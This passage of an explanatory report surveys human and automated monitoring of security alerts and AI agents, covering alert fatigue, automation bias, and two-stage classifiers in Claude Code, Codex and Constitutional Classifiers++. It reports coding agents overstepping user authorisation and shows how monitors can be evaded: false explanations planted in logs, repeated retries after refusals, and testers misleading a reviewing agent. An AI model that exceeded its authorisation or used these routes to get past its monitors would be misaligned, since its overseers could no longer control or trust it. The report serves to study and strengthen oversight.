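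The shortage is likely to be worse when reviewing a flag takes rarer expertise. A question about modifying a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and it may take a biologist to tell which. Five biologists who spend half an hour on each case can review 60 a day. If the monitor sends them 500 a day, 440 go unread, even if the operator could afford to have them all reviewed. Reviewing one more case then means skipping another, so the real cost of a review is the value of the one skipped, which is up to about $308 in the worked example.

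Review also reduces the privacy of the people whose activity is reviewed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would read 100,000 innocent conversations a day at the service with 10 million sessions. At 0.05%, they would still read about 1.8 million a year. An alert can therefore be worse for the user than an automatic refusal to answer one message, which may be annoying but doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. Sampling unflagged sessions to find misses is even more intrusive, because the operator has no reason to suspect any of those users. Operators can hide names or show only the flagged passage, but reviewers then have less context and may make more mistakes.

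Ndichu and colleagues note that privacy law covers alert data and that organisations rarely share it, so many have too little to train a good screening model. Federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model, might solve this. None of the 87 core studies had tried it for screening alerts.

Finally, some alerts are distressing to review, such as those for child abuse or threats of violence. A more precise monitor makes each hour of this work harder because more of the flags are real. If an operator limits each reviewer to four hours of such material a day instead of six, the service with 5,000 false alerts needs about 210 reviewers instead of 140. Automatic matching against files already reviewed can reduce the exposure, because nobody has to look at the same image twice.

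## How well people judge alerts that are mostly false

The worked example assumed a reviewer who recognises 90% of attacks and mistakes only 2% of harmless events for attacks. Both numbers were invented, and experiments with people suggest they are optimistic. A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the monitor, because mostly false alerts can make reviewers slower and more likely to miss an attack.

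### Unreliable alarms

"Alert fatigue" loosely describes the effects of handling too many alerts, most of them false, and one effect is that people stop responding. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews laboratory experiments on this. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on about that share of its alarms. People also responded more slowly to unreliable alarms because they stopped to check them. When they had too little information to check, they tended to either act on every alarm or ignore them all.

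When a quarter of alarms are right, acting on a quarter of them is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which ones are right. That person confirms attacks and harmless events at the same rate, so by the cost formula the review isn't worth doing even if it is free.

Layman and Roden's own experiment gave people the means to check. They recruited 52 volunteers at a US university, mostly novices, to play junior analysts. Each judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from, say, Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A guide listed typical travel times and innocent explanations. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other:

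| Average result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant, and each person in the second group had only seven attacks to find. The drop in precision mostly reflects the base rate, since the second group had 43 false alerts it could wrongly escalate instead of 25, though Layman and Roden treat the drop as a loss of accuracy. Going by the averages, the first group escalated about 28% of its false alerts and the second about 23%. The clear effect of the extra false alerts was to slow people down, with the second group taking 21 seconds per alert instead of 16.

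Nobody in this experiment worked for more than an hour, so it reveals little about people who have handled such alerts for months.

### What analysts mean by "false positive"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Yet only six thought current intrusion detection systems were inadequate.

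The interviews help explain this. The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst's remark about their own centre, not from a measurement. In the survey, one respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Some people used "false positive" only for plain errors, while others included "benign triggers", a term that an incident responder suggested in an interview. Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule against database attacks because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

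Alahmadi and colleagues drew five desirable properties from the complaints. An alert should be:

- reliable, which means that it doesn't depend on details attackers change often, such as web domains
- explainable, so that the analyst knows why it fired
- analytical, meaning that it supports the questions an analyst would ask
- contextual, with facts about the organisation such as its working hours
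- transferable, so that the tool can adapt to each organisation's network

The context needed to judge an alert can be mundane. One team mistook a lack of Friday traffic for a problem until it learned that the customer didn't work on Fridays. Analysts trusted alerts most when they had written the rules themselves and combined several sources of data.

Some analysts who worked for outside providers feared looking incompetent, so they passed doubtful alerts on to the customer instead of ignoring them. This makes missed attacks less likely, but the customer then has to sort out the false positives.

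The study is good evidence of how analysts see their work, but it did not measure how many attacks they missed. Managers helped recruit the participants, and only two survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The paper cites an earlier study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem.

In a famous case from 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target spotted the malware that criminals were using to steal card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert, but the team in Minneapolis did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alert, though one case can't establish that earlier false alarms were the cause.

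### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In these experiments, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare (in 1–30% of images) with searches where about half the images contained one. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets from other objects, but it made them demand much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations.

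A shift like this can change the best response to a flag. In the worked example with a $500 block, blocking at 1% precision costs $495. An alert costs $330 if the reviewer recognises 90% of attacks, but about $530 if the reviewer recognises 65%.

Experience doesn't seem to help. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although the rarity of targets is probably not the only cause.

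The laboratory average probably overstates the problem for security analysts. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and analysts seldom get such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite, counting milder cases as targets. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Finally, analysts can look up more information about an alert, whereas people searching an image can only keep looking.

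The closest evidence for security work is a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on spotting malicious emails. As Layman and Roden describe it, participants got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, but the effect appeared only when about 99% of emails were harmless. That may be why participants in Layman and Roden's own study, for whom 14% of alerts were real, did not clearly miss more real alerts. In many of the alert streams described earlier, 1% or less of the alerts are real.

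### Long sessions and the 1,053 testers

Attention can also fall over time. Classic experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert during a monotonous task, use brief signals that disappear if the person misses them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, by contrast, the image stays until the expert moves on. An alert also stays, so the greater risk is that reviewers give it too little thought, rather than fail to see it. Layman and Roden's participants decided faster as they went on, but this could have been due to either fatigue or learning.

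There are clearer figures in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic classifier stopped 89%. A research vendor ran it as a coding study. The 1,053 testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Approving the dangerous command had no harmful effect, because the vendor had changed only the text of the request. The full results for the testers and the classifier were:

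| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers caught six, or 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although people who saw fewer requests might have read them more carefully.

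Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue may not account for the whole decline, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even the early rate of 17% is very low, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. The testers may have expected every request to be harmless.

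Apart from Anthropic's commercial interest and the testers' low stakes, the main problem with these numbers is that Anthropic gives no matching false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier. Someone who refused one request in seven at random would have scored about 14% too. If testers refused harmless requests 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests in general, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, falling to 1.7 late in a session. For the classifier, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, but that figure comes from real use, not this test.

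Approving unfiltered requests also differs from investigating alerts, and each request interrupts a programmer who wants to do something else. An analyst who spends 10 to 20 minutes on an alert and can consult other records should do much better. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to approve a long series of unfiltered actions, but much weaker evidence about how well analysts in security operations centres judge alerts.

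### When people do push back

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This contrast suggests that the same people are attentive when a question covers the whole task and comes at a natural pause. The comparison is imperfect, since users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, and a 97% approval rate could be right if nearly all requests are harmless.

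By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Sometimes a request doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as when it named a script without showing what the script would do.

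People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which (39%) went beyond what they had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven, while an automatic reviewer blocked about 54%, a small gap for a study of this size. The participants had practised on examples, read plain-language descriptions and saw only 18 actions, and unwanted actions were common. The experiment can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but the result is what we would expect if rarity and long sessions are major causes of missed harm.

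### Deferring to the monitor

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring have found that people follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer with this bias may confirm false positives or trust the monitor when it clears an attack.

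In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested both kinds of error on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI agent's verdict with a short reason. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed two of its verdicts in each set of 25, one to "malicious" and one to "not malicious", and attached a plausible reason to each.

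| Agent's verdict | Agreed, after seeing the verdict | Reached the same verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear an email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked alone. A "malicious" verdict had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept such verdicts automatically. However, each group had little more than 50 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

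Some of this deference was reasonable. The analysts had learned beforehand that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they saw. Over all 25 emails, both groups found about the same share of attacks (81% with the agent and 82% without), but the group with the agent wrongly labelled 16% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 36% for the group without it. The agent mainly affected which attacks analysts missed, concentrating their misses on the attacks it had missed itself. This is a serious weakness if attackers can test which emails the agent clears.

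The trial also casts doubt on the assumption that reviewers wrongly confirm only 2% of harmless events. Analysts judged about half of the wrongly flagged emails malicious, whether or not they saw the verdict. If reviewers confirm half of a monitor's false positives, sending them the alerts protects harmless users much less than the worked example suggests.

### Fewer and better-sorted alerts

Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails that the agent has cleared, which is how Microsoft's product already works. On the original emails, this helped analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and about four-fifths of the gain came from the shorter queue. Microsoft sells the agent, but the result is plausible because most of the emails were harmless. However, nobody then catches the attacks that the agent misses. If the agent detects 80% of attacks, the share of attacks found falls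 from about 81% to 70%.

People don't necessarily judge alerts better when there are fewer of them. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked less overreach than the other groups and did not reliably save time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions that came up.

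There is little direct evidence on grading alerts by risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting an agent take low-risk actions freely, asking a person about risky ones and forbidding some entirely, but this is a proposal for future studies to test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine actions use up the attention a dangerous one needs. Its results come from a model of human fatigue rather than from studying people.

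### Showing confidence and reasons

A monitor could also show how likely each alert is to be right. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared ways of displaying confidence on a standard network dataset. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real. With one detection model, switching from a 70% confidence threshold to a display that recommended the 9% threshold cut missed attacks from 27,509 to 77 but raised false positives from 7,681 to 18,007.

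But these analysts were simulated, and each followed the assigned threshold exactly. The comparison therefore shows the value of a good threshold, but not whether a display would persuade anyone to use it. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 40 people. The real analysts in Bono's trial knew how accurate the agent was and still missed 46% of the attacks it cleared, though the trial had no comparison group without this information.

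Analysts often ask for explanations of alerts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on the machine's answer, but reduce it when checking that answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the log entry that triggered an alert should therefore be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the entry looks suspicious. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, but requires them to do the full work on every case.

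### Planted cases, rotation and structure

Operators can plant fake attacks for reviewers who miss real ones because they rarely see any. Many countries require airports to use software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the threat was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, planting one kind of target did not help students find a second kind that was never planted.

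Planted attacks may therefore do little to help reviewers recognise a new type of attack. The share of planted screens was also large, at a quarter. A team that can review 260 alerts a day would have to use 65 of those reviews on fake ones. Planting fewer would still let the operator measure how many attacks reviewers recognise, much as *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure the performance of whole security operations centres.

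Training reviewers on a higher share of real alerts may achieve some of the same benefit without using up review time. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment in which one group trained on alerts that were 52% real and another on alerts that were 12% real. In a later test, the first group found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

None of these experiments tested whether rotating reviewers or giving them breaks would keep their attention from falling. Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit would be limited, at least for permission requests, because even at the start of a session testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands.

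The most encouraging result from working analysts is that those who followed a set process for investigating alerts judged them more accurately. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with senior staff at a commercial security operations centre in the Netherlands to write a four-stage process for junior analysts. The analysts check whether an alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, how the affected machine normally behaves and whether there is evidence of a successful attack. Ten of the centre's junior analysts then judged 80 alerts each, mostly real ones from a customer's network, in a copy of their usual system. Those who followed the process were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert accurately. With only ten people, differences in skill between the two groups could account for some of the gain.

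## Second checks and milder interventions

An operator has options between sending reviewers mostly false alerts and blocking every flagged event. One is a second-stage check, a slower, more accurate test of the events the first monitor flagged. Another is to keep the automatic response but make it mild enough that a mistake does little damage.

### How errors combine over two stages

Suppose a system blocks an event only if a first monitor flags it and a second check confirms the flag. The system's true-positive rate is the first monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by the share of correct flags that the second check confirms. Its false-positive rate is the first monitor's false-positive rate multiplied by the share of false flags that the second check confirms. The second check can therefore remove false positives, but it will also wrongly clear some attacks that the first monitor flagged.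 It cannot catch attacks that the first monitor missed, because it never receives them.

The table applies this to the invented monitor that checked 1,000 events, with a second check that confirms 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones:

| System | Harmful events caught (of 20) | Harmless events flagged (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold, no second check | 16 | 49 | 25% |
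| Middle threshold, then second check | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Low threshold, then second check | 17.1 | 19.6 | 47% |

The system in the last row catches more attacks than the original monitor and flags fewer harmless events. An operator who adds a second check should therefore usually lower the first threshold too, because a false flag at that stage now only triggers the second check. The second check then has to process 215 events instead of 65, and the extra ones may be harder to classify.

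The calculation needs the second check's error rates on flagged events, not on ordinary traffic. A check that clears 99% of ordinary harmless events may clear a much smaller share of the harmless events that another monitor has already flagged.

### Claude Code's action classifier

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two stages. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit its current project without any check, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. In the first stage, the classifier gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the same model receives the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding.

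Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

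The second stage clears about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the flags on real overstepping. This raises the likelihood ratio from 11 to about 208. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, precision would rise from about 1% to 17%.

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, because the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

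The value of the second stage depends on the base rate and the cost of a wrongful block. With the losses from the worked example ($100,000 for an attack and $500 for a wrongful block), the second stage is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 260 actions are harmful. If a wrongful block costs $5, the limit is about 1 in 26,000. A second check that misses attacks is therefore harder to justify when wrongful blocks cost less.

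In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the shared history. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make this mistake, which may be why the second stage adds so many misses.

Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote synthetic attacks against it. The main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases,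 because the synthetic attacks differ from those cases.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

A first stage can also save computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the model has to compute anyway. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads and scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

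Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. At a service with 10 million queries a day, those rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. People could not do that many second checks, because at ten minutes each the work would take more than 15,000 reviewers.

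The paper compares four designs, with the computing cost of the previous generation set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate checks of question and answer) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
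| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous generation. But their own version of that generation refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The clear gain from the final design is that it uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Too few weaknesses were found to rank the designs reliably, but the counts don't suggest that the lightweight first stage lets more attacks through.

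### Language models that close alerts

Security teams increasingly use a language model as the second check on alerts that would otherwise go to analysts. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A first stage combined weak signals about the same people and machines into alerts. A language model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the accounts involved. It could close the alert if it classified the activity as harmless with at least 70% confidence.

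In one test, the first stage detected 39 of 73 attacks. Canale counted a detected attack as lost if triage left no alert about it for analysts:

| Triage | False alerts a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 of 39 |
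| Gemini 4, investigating with tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

With Gemini 4 reading every alert, analysts avoided 44 false alerts over the day and a half that Canale scored, but 12 attacks were missed. Avoiding fewer than four false alerts per missed attack is a very poor trade. However, the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were 1,000 times rarer and false alerts stayed the same, analysts would avoid about 3,700 false alerts for each missed attack. Reviewing those at $40 each would cost nearly $150,000, more than the attack would cost in the worked example. The same triage model could therefore be worth using at a real company, even though it was too risky in the simulation.

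Canale got much better results by limiting in advance which alerts the model could close. The riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. A better first stage also links signals from related people and machines. Over three simulated runs, this stage detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model answered. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the other 25 attacks. In three new runs, it lost 4 of 23.

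Even so, in the first three runs the model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks. No attack was lost, because each still had at least one open alert. An attack that sets off only one alert would have less protection.

Training a triage model can make it worse. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alert and 0 for passing one on, and −1 for closing a real alert and 0.5 for passing one on. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and passing it on scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, although in the worked example an alert with a 1% chance of being real was worth a review. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack that were not in the training data. That figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six training runs. Canale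 suggests that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

The small model also stated 90% confidence in every answer, so a rule based on its stated confidence could not hold back any of its mistakes. An operator who wants such a rule should first use labelled alerts to check that the model's confidence varies with its accuracy.

In the simulation, letting the model's verdict trigger containment automatically stopped 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and 6 human reviews a day. About 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Automation was faster but stopped about half as many attacks, so Canale recommends it only for a narrow set of clear cases where a mistake would do little damage.

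### Language models that investigate

A triage model can also look for more evidence before it decides. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that started with an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of network activity around a web server. The first call to a language model chose up to four ready-made database queries and some keywords to search for in the logs, and could add its own query. A program ran the searches, a second call summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call could also request one more round of searches.

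As a baseline, the researchers gave the alert and the summary directly to the model that delivers the verdict. None of the four models they tested ever called the attack malicious in this version. That 0% overstates the failure, since two of the models almost always answered "uncertain", a reasonable answer to so little evidence. With the searches, the verdicts were:

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Harmless activity called benign | Harmless activity called malicious |
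|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 0% |

The remaining verdicts were "uncertain", which would have left the alert to an analyst. GPT-5 mini had the best detection figure but would have saved analysts no work on false alerts, because it returned "uncertain" every time the activity was harmless. Claude 3 Haiku would have closed 89% of the false alerts and none of the real ones.

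These percentages come from running each model 100 times on each of only two 30-minute sets of logs, one with an attack and one without. The repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they give little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. The attack was also easy to recognise, with 286 failed logins for one user. The comparison with the baseline is still useful because the verdict model and its instructions were the same, so the improvement came from the extra steps and the evidence they collected.

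Canale found a less favourable tradeoff when models could investigate with tools. With Flash-Lite, the share of all attacks that reached analysts rose from 30% to 47%, but false alerts rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4's results changed in the same direction, but less. Looking for evidence seems to have made the models less likely to close alerts, real or false.

### Shared and independent errors

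The benefit of adding a second check whose errors are independent of the first depends on how the system combines the two. If the system blocks an event only when both monitors flag it, shared false positives reduce the benefit. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless events would both flag 0.25% of them if their errors were independent, but 5% if they flagged the same events. Shared misses do no extra damage, because an attack that the first monitor misses gets through whether or not the second would have flagged it.

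If either monitor's flag is enough for a block, an attack gets through only when both monitors miss it. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would jointly miss 4% if their misses were independent and 20% if they were identical. Shared false positives would be an advantage, since two flags on the same harmless event would cause only one block.

Claude Code's two stages use the same model and the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The second stage still clears 95% of the false flags, so most of them seem to come from the first stage's quick judgment and its instruction to err towards blocking, rather than from missing facts. When an error does come from a fact missing from both stages, such as whether a repository is public, the second check needs new information to fix it, not just more reasoning.

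A second check can also differ from the first in how it works. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get past the safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The final system uses a weighted sum of the probe and classifier scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. A very high probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier would not have flagged the exchange, whereas a system that requires both flags would let that exchange through.

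However, dividing the evidence between checks can make attacks easier. The previous generation of classifiers used one for the user's question and another for the answer, and attackers found ways to make the question and answer each look harmless on its own. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in a single classifier that read both together, though they found only two.

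### When attackers write what the check reads

Logs, commands and messages contain text that an attacker can choose, and a language model may read that text as evidence. Canale found that planted instructions rarely changed a triage model's verdict. Plausible but false explanations worked better, especially when the attacker could see the verdict and try again. Within eight tries, the attacker got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the alerts it had previously kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four tries. Telling the model to treat every field as data gives little protection against false explanations, because the model can still accept them as evidence.

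A second check that reads the same text as the first may therefore fail for the same reason. One defence is to withhold text that an attacker or the monitored agent could use to persuade the check. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it invented. But when Anthropic included the withheld text, the classifier performed worse on overstepping actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

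The other defence is to stop the model's verdicts from closing the most serious alerts. Under Canale's policy, an attacker who planted false explanations failed to hide any of seven attacks, because each had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks is a small sample, and a more capable attacker might do better. Hiding the verdict and limiting the number of tries should also help, since the attacker's success rate with Flash-Lite rose from 22% on the first try to 56% by the eighth.

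### Refusals that let the work continue

Even the best second check leaves some false positives, so the consequences of each one still matter. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. If each wrongful block ended the session, long tasks would often fail. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block, so a false positive usually leads to one more attempt.

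OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, a separate agent reviewed them and refused 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

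The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of synthetic overstepping actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of action caused by planted instructions. But it checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not detect harm done inside it. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where testers misled the agent into approving commands.

Both companies let users overrule a refusal, within limits. In OpenAI's Codex, the user can approve one retry of one exact action, and the reviewer still checks that retry. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, an approval typed into the conversation has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent will overwrite. The user can then correct a wrongful block with one message, but a vague "go ahead" doesn't switch off the check.

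### Calling a person after repeated refusals

An agent that can retry after a refusal gets several chances to get a harmful action past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful attempts at random, a persistent agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time, and within 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The real figures should be lower, since the classifier will probably treat variations of one command alike, but retries clearly still need some limit.

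Claude Code alerts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, three random mistakes in a row would occur only about once in 15 million sequences of three actions, so a run of refusals suggests either a real problem or a repeated mistake with one cause. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can fix. These alerts are also much rarer than ordinary permission requests, which may help users notice real problems, since the 1,053 testers caught few of the dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones.

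Nobody is available to answer during an unattended run. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. It now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue. This makes a false positive less disruptive but gives a persistent agent more attempts, so it works better against honest mistakes than against an agent that an attacker has taken over.

### Holds, slower service and proof of identity

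A hold causes little disruption when the second check is fast. The models in Canale's study took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds per alert, which most users would tolerate occasionally. They would be less likely to accept a ten-minute wait for a human reviewer. When a cybersecurity or biology request needs extra checks, OpenAI sometimes lets users choose between waiting and retrying with a faster model that may be less capable.

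Like Microsoft's specification for agents, Claude Code fails closed if the server returns no verdict. If a check times out in Codex, the agent is told so, and told that a timeout alone does not show the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a harmless method because of a technical fault.

Slowing an account down is useful against attacks that depend on volume, but not against an attack that needs only one request. In the campaign that CrowdStrike described, attackers made nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have allowed 120, and few people typing their own questions would have noticed it. The delay also gives reviewers time to act before much harm is done.

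Asking for proof of identity checks who the user is, not what they wrote. This is useful when harmless requests trigger the monitor, such as those from security researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic monitors may affect people doing legitimate security work, and lets them apply for trusted access. For individuals, the conditions include identity verification and a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password insufficient. A legitimate user verifies their identity once rather than at every false positive, and an attacker can't pass the check by rewording a request. But verification doesn't show what a genuine professional intends to do, so verified accounts still need monitoring.

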